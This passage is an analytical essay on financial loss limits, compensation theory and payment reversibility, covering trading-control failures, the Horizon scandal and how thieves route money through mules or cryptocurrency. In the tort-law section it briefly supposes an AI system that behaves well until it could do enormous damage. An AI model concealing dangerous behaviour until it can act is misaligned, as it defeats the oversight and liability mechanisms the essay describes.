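These figures are the value of the orders. The loss is usually much smaller, because a broker that buys unwanted shares can sell them again. If every order executed and the broker lost 5 per cent on resale, the fault would cost $36 million without the cap and $1.5 million with it. Someone who makes an irrevocable payment to a thief receives nothing to resell, so the whole amount is at risk.

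A per-transaction cap is much weaker than an aggregate one, because anyone can split a transaction. Suppose a bank caps each payment at $10,000 and a thief wants $100,000. He sends ten payments of $10,000, and all of them go through. If the bank also caps the day's total at $25,000, it rejects the third payment, which would bring the total to $30,000. The thief can send another $5,000 and then has to stop for the day, however small he makes the payments.

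Honest firms also split orders to get under a limit. In May 2018 a client of Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to move 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank. Citigroup was to buy and sell the same number at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. Each order exceeded the exchange's cap of €20 million, and the exchange rejected both. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares, with no price limit, into the closing auction. Without a matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

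An aggregate cap has to cover every route by which value can leave. The SEC gives the example of a broker that allows a customer $1 million of exposure across five exchanges. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each exchange, but it can't let the customer use the unused part of one exchange's limit at another. If the broker set a limit of $1 million at each exchange, the real cap would be $5 million.

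### The Market Access Rule

Before 2010, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks on the way. Traders called this naked access. The SEC banned it that November by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which covers brokers' own trading as well as their customers'. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to:

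- reject orders that would exceed a credit threshold for each customer or a capital threshold for the broker itself;
- reject orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, or that look like duplicates;
- block orders that would break rules applying before entry, and trades in securities that the customer or broker may not trade;
- restrict the trading systems to authorised people, and send surveillance staff immediate reports of executed trades.

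The broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide for brokers, adds that periodic tests of the controls should support the certification.

Orders count toward the thresholds when the broker enters them, before anyone knows whether they will execute. Some firms objected that this would greatly overstate their exposure, because certain trading strategies involve canceling most orders. The SEC let them discount unexecuted orders with a statistical model, provided they keep checking its accuracy. A broker whose records show that one order in ten executes might count $10 million of orders as $1 million. But those records come from normal trading, and if a faulty program sent orders that all executed,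 the broker's exposure could be ten times its threshold.

The rule doesn't set a threshold amount. The SEC's staff leave it to the broker's business judgement, but expect the broker to show how the amount meaningfully limits its exposure. A broker may raise a threshold after hitting it, if it follows its procedures and records the reason. This flexibility is useful when a client has a genuine large order, but dangerous if staff assume that the limit is wrong rather than the order.

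The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router ran out of control without an effective capital threshold to stop it. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports that the SEC has proposed a small amendment to the rule, which would remove references to another trading rule that the agency wants to repeal.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London trading firm to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a global share index. To offset part of the resulting risk, a trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the notice from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) describe what happened next.

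The tool the trader might have used to build the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly in the order system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each worth more than $7,600. This created orders worth $444 billion to sell 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. The price feed behind it had failed, and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

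At 8.56 a.m. a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The firm's two relevant hard blocks capped each stock's order at $2 billion and 200 million shares. Most of the warnings concerned soft blocks, which a trader can override, such as a $50 million threshold for each order. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without reading the whole list.

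One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, so it should have revealed the error. But it relied on the missing market data, so its warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" being the basket's total value). According to the PRA, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this warning. A second box showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended sale, but the trader clicked "OK".

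| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system refused on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Went to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade at cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

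The seven orders were refused on arrival because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, which was partly luck. Together, the hard blocks and these refusals stopped $255 billion before trading began.

The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is roughly the average price a share trades at over the day. The algorithm splits each order into small pieces and releases them in proportion to the usual trading volume at each time of day. Traders use it to avoid moving the price, but that morning it also worked as a velocity limit. It sold about $100 million of shares a minute, so after 14 minutes it had sold less than 1 per cent of what it had received. An algorithm that sent whole orders at once could have put most of the $189 billion on the market before anyone reacted.

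Four automatic controls also suspended orders while the algorithm was selling. Most of the suspension alerts concerned how fast the system was sending messages. Another control suspended an order once the stock's price had moved 15 per cent, and caught only eight. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and never reviewed it. The FCA found that the 5 per cent threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales.

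Human monitoring did not help. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. The desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it checked newswires and called other desks to find the cause. A second monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the relevant alerts. That team e-mailed at 9.31, received no reply and followed up four hours later.

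The trader found the mistake at 9.07 while checking a colleague's entry in a risk system, which showed that the desk had sold far more than it had bought. The orders were cancelled at 9.10, after several attempts. By then an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4 per cent from its previous close, though the drop lasted only minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. If the algorithm had kept selling at the same average rate until the 9.31 e-mail, it would have sold about $3.5 billion.

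Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The same block in London would have rejected the entire $444 billion basket. The $2 billion cap on each stock did not effectively limit the total, because a basket splits an order across many stocks. With 349 stocks, the cap allowed a basket of up to $698 billion. Within two weeks Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London, cut the cap per stock to $250 million and restored the 5 per cent price threshold. The lower cap alone would still have allowed a 349-stock basket of $87 billion.

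The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total. The PRA had warned it repeatedly about weak trading controls in the preceding years.

### What a limit needs

A limit works only if it is low enough to stop an error. Between late 2012 and mid-2014, Merrill Lynch's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times, and some share prices fell 99 per cent before recovering within seconds. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 a day. The SEC found that Merrill had violated the Market Access Rule by setting its limits too high to be effective.

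Limits also need protection from the people and software they constrain. The PRA found that Citigroup's derivatives traders changed the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. Of those changes, 31 raised the limit. In 2021 the firm switched off a check in its order router that another system already performed, and a bug disabled the router's duplicate-order check as well. That May the router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one client, and more than a million in total, before staff stopped it. The firm's monitors had seen nothing because the disabled check generated the alerts. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the FCA told banks in November to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after finding failures that had led to unintended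 positions.

To enforce a limit, software has to measure the harm, or something closely related to it, in advance. This is easier in finance because almost every order can be given a dollar value. Even so, Citigroup's warning about the basket's total value failed when the price feed failed, and the system let the trader continue. A safer design would reject any order whose size it can't calculate, though it would also block some good orders when data are missing.

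The cap must also be small enough that the firm could survive losing the full amount. If Citigroup had sold a $4 billion basket by mistake and lost the same proportion as it did on the $1.4 billion, it would have lost about $137 million, and perhaps more because larger sales push prices down further. A bank of its size can absorb that. But a cap cannot make an activity safe if even the smallest useful amount of it could be ruinous. The same problem would apply to limits on AI systems.

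## Why monetary losses can be compensated

A limit caps the loss from an error, and somebody can often repay the money that is lost. Repayment works unusually well for money because, unlike a wedding ring or a leg, money is fungible, meaning that any unit can replace any other.

### Full compensation

Full compensation is the payment, *C*, that leaves a person as well off as before the loss. If a bank's program wrongly takes $500 from Bob and the bank returns it before he needs it, *C* is $500, whether Bob is rich or poor. Delay makes *C* larger. If Bob's rent payment bounces before the bank returns the money and his landlord charges him $35, *C* is at least $535.

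After an injury, *C* is much harder to find. Economists describe how well off someone is with a utility function, which gives a number to each combination of wealth and health. A bounded utility function has a ceiling that extra money approaches but never reaches. Suppose that when Ann has *w* thousand dollars, her utility is

*U* = *k* × *w* / (*w* + 10),

where the ceiling *k* depends on her health. In good health *k* is 100, so with $90,000 her utility is 90. An injury lowers the ceiling, and she then needs more money to get back to 90:

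| Ceiling after the injury | Wealth needed | Full compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| 91 | $900,000 | $810,000 |
| 90.1 | $9 million | $8.91 million |
| 90 or lower | No amount is enough | No finite payment |

The result in the last row depends on utility having a ceiling. If utility instead rises without limit as wealth grows, some finite payment always suffices, although it can be very large. For example, if Ann's utility were the natural logarithm of her wealth and an injury lowered her utility by 5, she would need about $13.3 million. Under either assumption, no payment can compensate a person for their own death, because they can't receive it, and extinction would leave nobody else to receive one.

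### Means and ends

The political philosopher Robert Goodin asked what people want money for. In *Theories of compensation*, he distinguished two kinds of compensation, a distinction he first published in 1989. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, as an artificial limb does for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation offers them different satisfactions, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement, and may leave them as well off as before but in a different way.

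When someone loses money, compensating them with money replaces the means they lost. The same is true when they lose a mass-produced car, because they can buy another just like it. Goodin thought the existence of a market in such goods mattered more than the fact that it prices them.

Economists can object that if Ann would have been equally happy with her old life or with a new one plus a large cheque, it shouldn't matter which she gets. Goodin replied that Ann wasn't asked, and that forcing people to give up their goals interferes with their lives even if they would have accepted the trade. He compared it to someone selling his house without permission and defending the sale because the price was excellent.

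He also cited a survey for the commission that considered a third London airport. Interviewers asked residents what price would just compensate them for leaving their homes, and 8 per cent said they wouldn't move at any price. The economist E. J. Mishan suggested that a good interviewer might have got them to name a figure. Goodin thought they meant that money couldn't replace things like lost friends, however well off it made them. The survey suggests that many people don't think a payment puts things right, but it doesn't establish that utility has a ceiling.

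Goodin still wanted irreplaceable losses compensated as well as possible, but he argued that the prospect of compensation can't justify deliberately causing them, so prevention is better. *The Irreplaceability of Place* is more pessimistic about islanders who lose their homeland to climate change. It argues that both kinds of compensation fail them, and that offering substitutes can sometimes add to the harm.

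Even a purely monetary loss can force someone to give up what they planned to do with the money if repayment comes late. Suppose a bank's error makes Bob's $20,000 house deposit disappear for a month, and the seller finds another buyer. The bank can return the $20,000 with interest, but Bob can no longer buy that house.

### Harms that people may cause and pay for

The law lets people cause some harms as long as they pay for them, and forbids others whatever they offer to pay. The legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, explained this by sorting legal protection into three types:

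- A liability rule lets someone take or destroy a thing if they pay a value that a court or other public body sets.
- A property rule requires the owner's consent, at a price the owner accepts.
- An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even if both sides want it.

The same thing can be protected in more than one way. A neighbour who wants a house must persuade the owner to sell, but the government can take the house for a road and pay the owner its assessed value.

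Calabresi and Melamed argued that the law can't simply charge a thief the value of what he stole, because a court can only approximate what the thing was worth to its owner, and a thief's willingness to pay that sum doesn't show that he values it more. Criminal law adds a penalty to deter people from turning property rules, which require the owner's consent to a transfer, into liability rules, which let someone take a thing by paying a price set by a court. Calabresi and Melamed thought the argument applied even more strongly to violations of the body.

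A careful driver who injures a pedestrian, by contrast, could not have negotiated with her beforehand. A bank can't negotiate with the customers its software errors will wrong either, because it doesn't know in advance who they will be. A liability rule suits the bank's case especially well because the court doesn't have to guess the value of Bob's missing $500.

But the law also applies liability rules to accidental injuries that money can't repair. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledged that putting a price on a lost leg would seem callous, and that markets do little to help set one. A driver who causes such an injury may pay for it afterward because bargaining beforehand was impractical, but the payment doesn't restore the leg. They also wrote that one reason to forbid people from selling their right to be free of pollution is that later generations might inherit hazards they could not reverse.

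One objection is that courts award damages for death and injury, and insurers sell cover against both. If these losses have prices, perhaps they differ from monetary losses only in being larger.

However, putting a price on a loss doesn't always make up for it. Damages for a death can support the victim's family and deter careless driving, but they do nothing for the person who died. Some courts have awarded damages for lost enjoyment of life to people whose brain injuries left them unaware of the loss. Goodin explained these awards as a deterrent, because otherwise it would be cheaper to injure someone severely than mildly.

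Insurance decisions provide similar evidence. In an example Goodin took from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, a woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10 to 5 per cent. That implies she values avoiding the disease's effect on her body at $100,000. Yet she might sensibly insure only her medical expenses, because a payout could cover surgery but couldn't give her back a healthy breast. The $100,000 figure is a useful guide to how much to spend on prevention, but paying her that amount wouldn't necessarily compensate her.

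### The judgment-proof problem

To repay a loss, someone has to identify the victim and establish how much they lost. Repayment also requires a payer with enough money and a court or regulator that can compel payment. Synapse's customers had neither reliable records of their balances nor a solvent company to claim from. By contrast, British payment firms refund most fraud victims even when the thief no longer has the money, because the firms can afford it and the law requires it.

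Lawyers call a party judgment proof if it can't pay the full amount it legally owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this weakens prevention as well as compensation. A firm with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because it can't lose more than it has.

In his model, *x* is the cost of the care a firm takes, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, and *ℓ* is the harm an accident would cause. The efficient level of care minimises

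*x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*.

A firm that is indifferent to risk and has assets *y*, smaller than *ℓ*, will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

Suppose an accident would cost $100,000, of which the firm would pay only $30,000, and a $2,000 safeguard would cut its probability from 10 to 5 per cent. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. But the firm won't buy it, because it reduces the firm's own expected payment by only $1,500.

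This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the firm must pay for any accident it causes. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing. If a court would count the safeguard as proper care, buying it for $2,000 removes the firm's entire expected payment of $3,000, so the firm buys it. A firm with assets below $20,000 still wouldn't, because its expected payment would be less than the safeguard's cost.

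Insurance could pay the victims, but a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. Without the safeguard, full cover at a fair price would cost the firm $10,000, and $7,000 of that would pay for harm it could otherwise leave its victims to bear. Shavell gave the larger example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

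Governments can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that these rules can improve safety but may also shut out small firms whose work is worthwhile. Compulsory insurance can make firms less careful if the insurer can't see their precautions.

Some AI companies already have this problem on a small scale. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that many sellers of AI legal services are young companies with limited funds and their contracts often restrict what customers can claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether developers of the most advanced systems could pay about $20 billion in damages. Insurers could feasibly cover most or all of that amount, but the paper treats existential risks as commercially uninsurable.

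### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that compensation would not be feasible after a truly catastrophic failure, and argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. To make developers take account of that harm before a catastrophe happens, he proposes that courts add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's own loss, in some smaller cases. The damages would apply when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for and that is associated with an uninsurable risk.

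A simplified version of the arithmetic is

punitive damages = (probability of catastrophe × size of its loss) / probability of a near miss.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. If a related near miss has a one-in-100 chance each year, the court would charge $1 billion for each near miss, so the developer's expected payments would also be $10 million a year. If near misses are 100 times rarer, the charge becomes $100 billion. Few companies could pay that, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Weil would also require insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

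The proposal depends on smaller incidents occurring before a catastrophe. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter large incidents that aren't associated with more probable small ones. If an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand. He adds, in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability can't deal well with races between developers. If one company's advance pushes its rivals to be less careful, making that company pay for the harm its rivals cause wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

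Developers might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. A company could add a filter that stops small, embarrassing mistakes but leaves the underlying fault in place. It would then avoid punitive damages, and those mistakes would no longer warn others about the fault. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger. He proposes tying the damages closely to whether the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

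That is difficult for courts, because a judge would have to estimate the probability and cost of an event that has never happened, and how much a particular precaution would have changed them. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung consider tort law useful for filling the gap until governments regulate advanced AI directly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability's main advantage is that it directly addresses the core policy problem.

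If the scheme worked, it would make a catastrophe less likely, but it would not compensate the victims of one that happened anyway. It therefore does not weaken this part of the non-transfer claim.

### The Horizon scandal

Finance has also caused harm that money can't repair. Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to Britain's Post Office, which finished installing it in branches by early 2002. Bugs sometimes made a branch's accounts show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that the software could produce false data. It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known.

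Postmasters, who run branches under contract, complained about Horizon's figures almost from the start, but the Post Office insisted that the figures were accurate. It held postmasters liable for the false shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. In 2019 a judge accepted the main arguments of about 555 people who had sued the Post Office.

The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people using Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60, and possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. Some of those convicted went to prison. Others became bankrupt because they couldn't pay what the Post Office said they owed, and many faced abuse from neighbours.

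Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon, including those of six former postmasters. The inquiry could not establish the cause of each death but did not rule out that all of them were linked to Horizon. At least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide because of their experiences with Horizon or the Post Office, and ten of them had attempted it.

By 30 September 2026 the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, an average of roughly £120,000 each. They had settled 87 per cent of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) gives an earlier total of £1,666 million, including £387 million paid through the two schemes for people with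 wrongful convictions.

Some of this money replaces means in Goodin's sense. If a postmaster paid £5,000 towards a shortfall that never existed, the schemes can return the £5,000 with interest. For a prison sentence or a ruined reputation, they can only pay for other satisfactions. The inquiry recommended that "full and fair" redress should match the top of the range a civil court would usually award, with room to depart from the legal rules if fairness demands it. Even this generous standard cannot restore the years that postmasters lost.

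Even monetary compensation has been slow and difficult, although the government is funding it and the courts work. The Post Office and its lawyers often took an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to claimants, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*. Some claimants died before they received a final decision.

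Many claimants accepted a fixed payment of £75,000 instead of having their losses assessed, but they still had to show that a shortfall had probably occurred, which was difficult when records were missing. In May 2026, the Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* announced a process for people with incomplete records and appeals for those who now think £75,000 was too little. The scheme for wrongful convictions will take new claims until 31 July 2027, and a separate scheme for relatives should start processing claims early that year.

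Each false shortfall began as a wrong number in a ledger, and a reversing entry could have corrected it in minutes. The harm became irreversible when people acted on the number as if it were true. Few financial firms investigate and prosecute people over shortfalls recorded by their own software, as the Post Office did, but Horizon shows that an accounting error that is easy to correct can still cause irreversible harm.

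### Financial crises and intolerable harm

A financial crisis can also harm people who had no part in the transactions that went wrong. In *Driverless Finance* (2020), Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, notes that past crises increased unemployment, poverty and crime, which indirectly damaged people's health and led to premature deaths. She fears that trading and lending algorithms could make crises worse by acting too fast for people to intervene, or by all reacting in the same way.

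These losses are hard to compensate even in principle. A factory worker who loses her job in a recession can't show which bank's program was responsible, and the bank may have failed by then. Governments can pay her unemployment benefits, but the money comes from taxes in a shrinking economy, and it doesn't restore any health she has lost.

Allen argues that measures taken after a crisis starts have limited power to contain it, so regulators should act beforehand, even if they can't measure the risk. Among other precautions, she suggests that financial contracts that execute themselves on a shared ledger should include a way to halt them, and that identifiable operators should have the power to undo mistaken transactions.

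Her evidence about the harm of past crises is stronger than her evidence about algorithms. When she wrote, many of the new businesses she discussed were still small, and none had been through a crisis. She also said she focused on the dangers because others had already covered the benefits.

British regulators recognise that a refund won't fix every harm a customer can suffer. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority requires banks and many other firms to identify the services whose disruption could cause customers "intolerable harm", which it describes as harm from which people can't easily recover. The harm may be financial, if the firm can't return a customer to the correct position afterwards, or a serious non-financial effect that nobody can properly remedy.

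For each of these services, the firm must set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it can allow before the harm becomes intolerable. The tolerance must include a length of time. If a bank's payment system fails for an hour, Ann can pay for her groceries later and the bank can refund any late fees. If it fails for four days and she can't buy her medicine, she may end up in hospital, which a refund can't undo.

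## How thieves turn reversible transfers into irreversible ones

Unlike a software error, a thief chooses the route stolen money takes. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley examined that choice for a criminal who has stolen a bank password. They developed the argument further in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012), concluding that a password alone is nearly worthless because the thief can see the money but can't transfer it out irreversibly.

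### Why a password is not enough

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. Most banks waive even the $50.

Such a generous rule invites customers to fake thefts from their own accounts. Suppose Ann could use her password to send $9,000 to an account she secretly controls, and nobody could trace or recall the money. She could then repudiate the transfer (deny having made it) and collect another $9,000 from the bank. Better passwords wouldn't prevent this, because Ann would be using her own.

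Banks promise refunds and stay in business, so Florêncio and Herley infer that banks don't offer transfers that are both irreversible and easy to repudiate. A cash withdrawal is irreversible, but it requires a card and a PIN and usually happens in front of a camera. To get a cashier's cheque, a customer has to appear in person, show identification and sign. Anyone can repudiate a transfer that required only a password, so the bank has to be able to reverse it. A thief who has only Ann's password can therefore make only reversible transfers.

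He could try many small payments and hope that Ann misses them. But to take $10,000 in 1,000 payments of $10, with an even chance that she notices none of them, he needs

(1 − *p*)^1000 > 0.5,

where *p* is the chance that she notices any one payment. That requires *p* to be below 0.07 per cent.

The inference about banks is the weakest step, since a bank might tolerate some self-theft in order to offer convenient payments. US banks now offer instant payments that are irrevocable even though Regulation E covers them. But these payments identify the receiving account, so Ann would still need one that nobody could link to her.

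### The $9,000 example

Thieves use money mules, people who receive stolen funds in their accounts and pass them on. Some mules believe they have a real job, such as handling payments for a foreign company. The thief sends a reversible payment from the victim's account to the mule, who then sends an irreversible one to the thief. The mule can make the irreversible payment because he can show his own identification and sign for it, which also makes it hard for him to deny that he authorized it.

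In the 2012 example, the thief sends $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100:

| | Before discovery | After discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

Once the victim reports the theft, her bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule's account. The mule has only the $900 commission left, so he is $8,100 in debt. The thief has gained the $8,100 that the mule lost, and Florêncio and Herley conclude that the thief was really stealing from the mule.

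The mule owes the money, but mules are often poor, and if one can't pay, a bank takes the loss. In their earlier paper, Florêncio and Herley guessed that banks recover about 30 per cent from mules, a figure they took from a report on fraudulent cheques. At that rate, the mule would pay $2,430 of the $8,100 and a bank would lose the other $5,670.

### Evidence that emptying accounts is hard

Florêncio and Herley cite five thefts that the journalist Brian Krebs had documented:

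| Victim | Stolen | Blocked or reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Title Services | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 | 90% |
| Experi-Metal | $1,900,000 | $1,340,000 | 71% |
| Hillary Machinery | $801,495 | $600,000 | 75% |
| MECA | $217,000 | $147,000 | 68% |
| United Way of Massachusetts Bay | $110,000 | $110,000 | 100% |

Together the banks stopped or recovered 79 per cent of the money. But these are cases that one journalist happened to cover, and all the victims were organisations, which Regulation E doesn't protect.

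Stolen passwords were also cheap. One study found sellers offering access to $10 million for $500, and the security company Symantec found access to $5.3 billion offered for $163 million, or about three cents on the dollar. A thief who could easily empty an account would not sell the password so cheaply. Florêncio and Herley therefore argued that the bottleneck was the supply of mules, and cited Cisco's estimate that there might be 10,000 stolen passwords for every available mule.

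The prices are weaker evidence than they look, because researchers had seen advertisements but no completed sales, and many of the sellers were cheats. In an earlier paper, Florêncio and Herley had themselves attributed the low prices to buyers' fear of being cheated.

The thieves' choice of targets is better evidence. In phishing, a criminal uses a fake message or website to trick people into revealing their passwords. Florêncio and Herley report that the four largest US investment firms, including Fidelity, together drew less than 1 per cent of phishing attacks in 2007, while PayPal drew 40 per cent. They estimate that Fidelity held 100 times more money than PayPal, and it asked customers only for a username and password. But Fidelity's customers rarely sent money out, whereas PayPal was built for payments between strangers.

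Florêncio and Herley limited their 2012 conclusions to thieves who steal passwords to get money from US consumers' bank accounts.

### The least reversible exit

One part of their reasoning does extend to any attacker who can choose how value leaves a system. Suppose the attacker can use one of several exits. For exit *j*, let *A*ⱼ be the most he can move before someone stops him, and let *r*ⱼ be the recovery rate. If the exits cost him about the same to use, he picks the one that leaves him with the most:

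expected loss = maximum over the exits he can reach of (1 − *r*ⱼ) × *A*ⱼ.

A thief who can move the same amount through every exit picks the one with the lowest recovery rate, so the amount he can expect to keep depends on that rate, not on the average across exits.

Take a payment company that recovers 95 per cent of wrong card payments but only 5 per cent of wrong cryptocurrency payments. Its customers send 98 per cent of their money by card. If software errors affect both channels in proportion to their use, the company recovers about 93 per cent of the money and loses $680 for every $10,000 sent in error. A thief with access to $10,000 can choose between

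card: 0.05 × $10,000 = $500

cryptocurrency: 0.95 × $10,000 = $9,500.

He chooses cryptocurrency, and the loss is 14 times as large as for an error of the same size.

Raising the card recovery rate to 99 per cent would not reduce this loss. A $400 limit on cryptocurrency payments would reduce the thief's take through that exit to $380, so he would do better with the card, which yields $480. If he can use both exits, he gets $860, so the maximum understates the loss.

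This weakens Lampson's explanation of security against attackers more than it weakens the dependence claim. Even if "almost any transaction can be undone", a thief will look for one that can't. Software errors aren't aimed at the least reversible transactions, so a high average recovery rate could still explain why finance tolerates such errors.

The formula also assumes that the attacker wants to keep what he takes. An attacker who only wants to destroy something doesn't need a way to get money out. Florêncio and Herley suggested it was good news that hackers had turned from vandalism to profit, because getting away with money is much harder than "simply smashing things up".

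### Bangladesh Bank and Bybit

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment instructions in its name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They asked for nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh Bank's account there. The New York Fed made five payments, worth $101 million, and held back the rest.

One payment, of $20 million, went to Sri Lanka, where a misspelt name raised suspicion and the money was returned. The other four, worth a total of $81 million, went to accounts at a bank in Manila. The theft ran across the weekends in Dhaka and New York and a public holiday in Manila, which delayed Bangladesh's requests to stop the payments. By then most of the money had gone into casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not cover at the time. Bangladesh recovered about $15 million of it.

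The overall recovery rate was about 35 per cent, but it was 100 per cent in Sri Lanka and 19 per cent in the Philippines. The New York Fed saved far more money by refusing to make other payments than the recalls recovered.

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. They had tampered with software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so a fraudulent transfer looked routine. They didn't need a money mule to make the theft irreversible, because the first transfer was already final.

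Anyone could follow the stolen coins on the blockchain, but that did little to recover them. Two months later Bybit's chief executive said that more than two-thirds were still traceable and about 4 per cent were frozen. Tracing coins is of limited use if nobody can reach the recipient, and Ethereum's developers rejected calls to roll back the blockchain. Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to cover its customers' balances, so the company bore the loss instead of its customers.

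### Losses by payment method

National statistics broadly fit the formula. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collected reports of $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025. *The Rising Scam Economy* (FTC, 2026) says victims most often named credit cards as the payment method but lost the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency. *New FBI Report* (2026), from AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, puts the losses at more than $4 billion through bank transfers and cryptocurrency, compared with $736.9 million through credit cards and payment apps.

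The average loss per report differs even more. Using FTC data for 2024, economists at the Kansas City Fed, one of the 12 regional banks of the US central bank, calculated these averages:

| Payment method | Average reported loss |
|---|---|
| Bank transfer | $44,000 |
| Cryptocurrency | $30,000 |
| Cheque, cash or money transfer | $14,000 |
| Payment app | $4,000 |
| Credit, debit or gift card | $3,000 |

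Scammers often tell victims how to pay, but their preferences are not the only explanation for these figures. Cards have spending limits, and someone who thinks she is making a large investment would probably use a bank transfer anyway. Bank transfers rank first even though banks can sometimes recall them. This is consistent with the formula, because most people can send much more from a bank account than they hold in cryptocurrency.

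The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses reported in complaints about internet crime. Cryptocurrency was involved in 18 per cent of the complaints but 54 per cent of the losses.

In Britain, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) separates unauthorised fraud from authorised fraud, in which the victim is tricked into paying. Unauthorised card fraud averaged £158 per case in 2025, and banks refund almost all of it. Victims of authorised fraud lost £576.4 million and got back £354.3 million, or 61 per cent. The share returned varied with the type of scam:

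| Scam | Lost in 2025 | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal poses as police or bank staff | £55.5 million | 80% |
| Goods that never arrive | £118.1 million | 78% |
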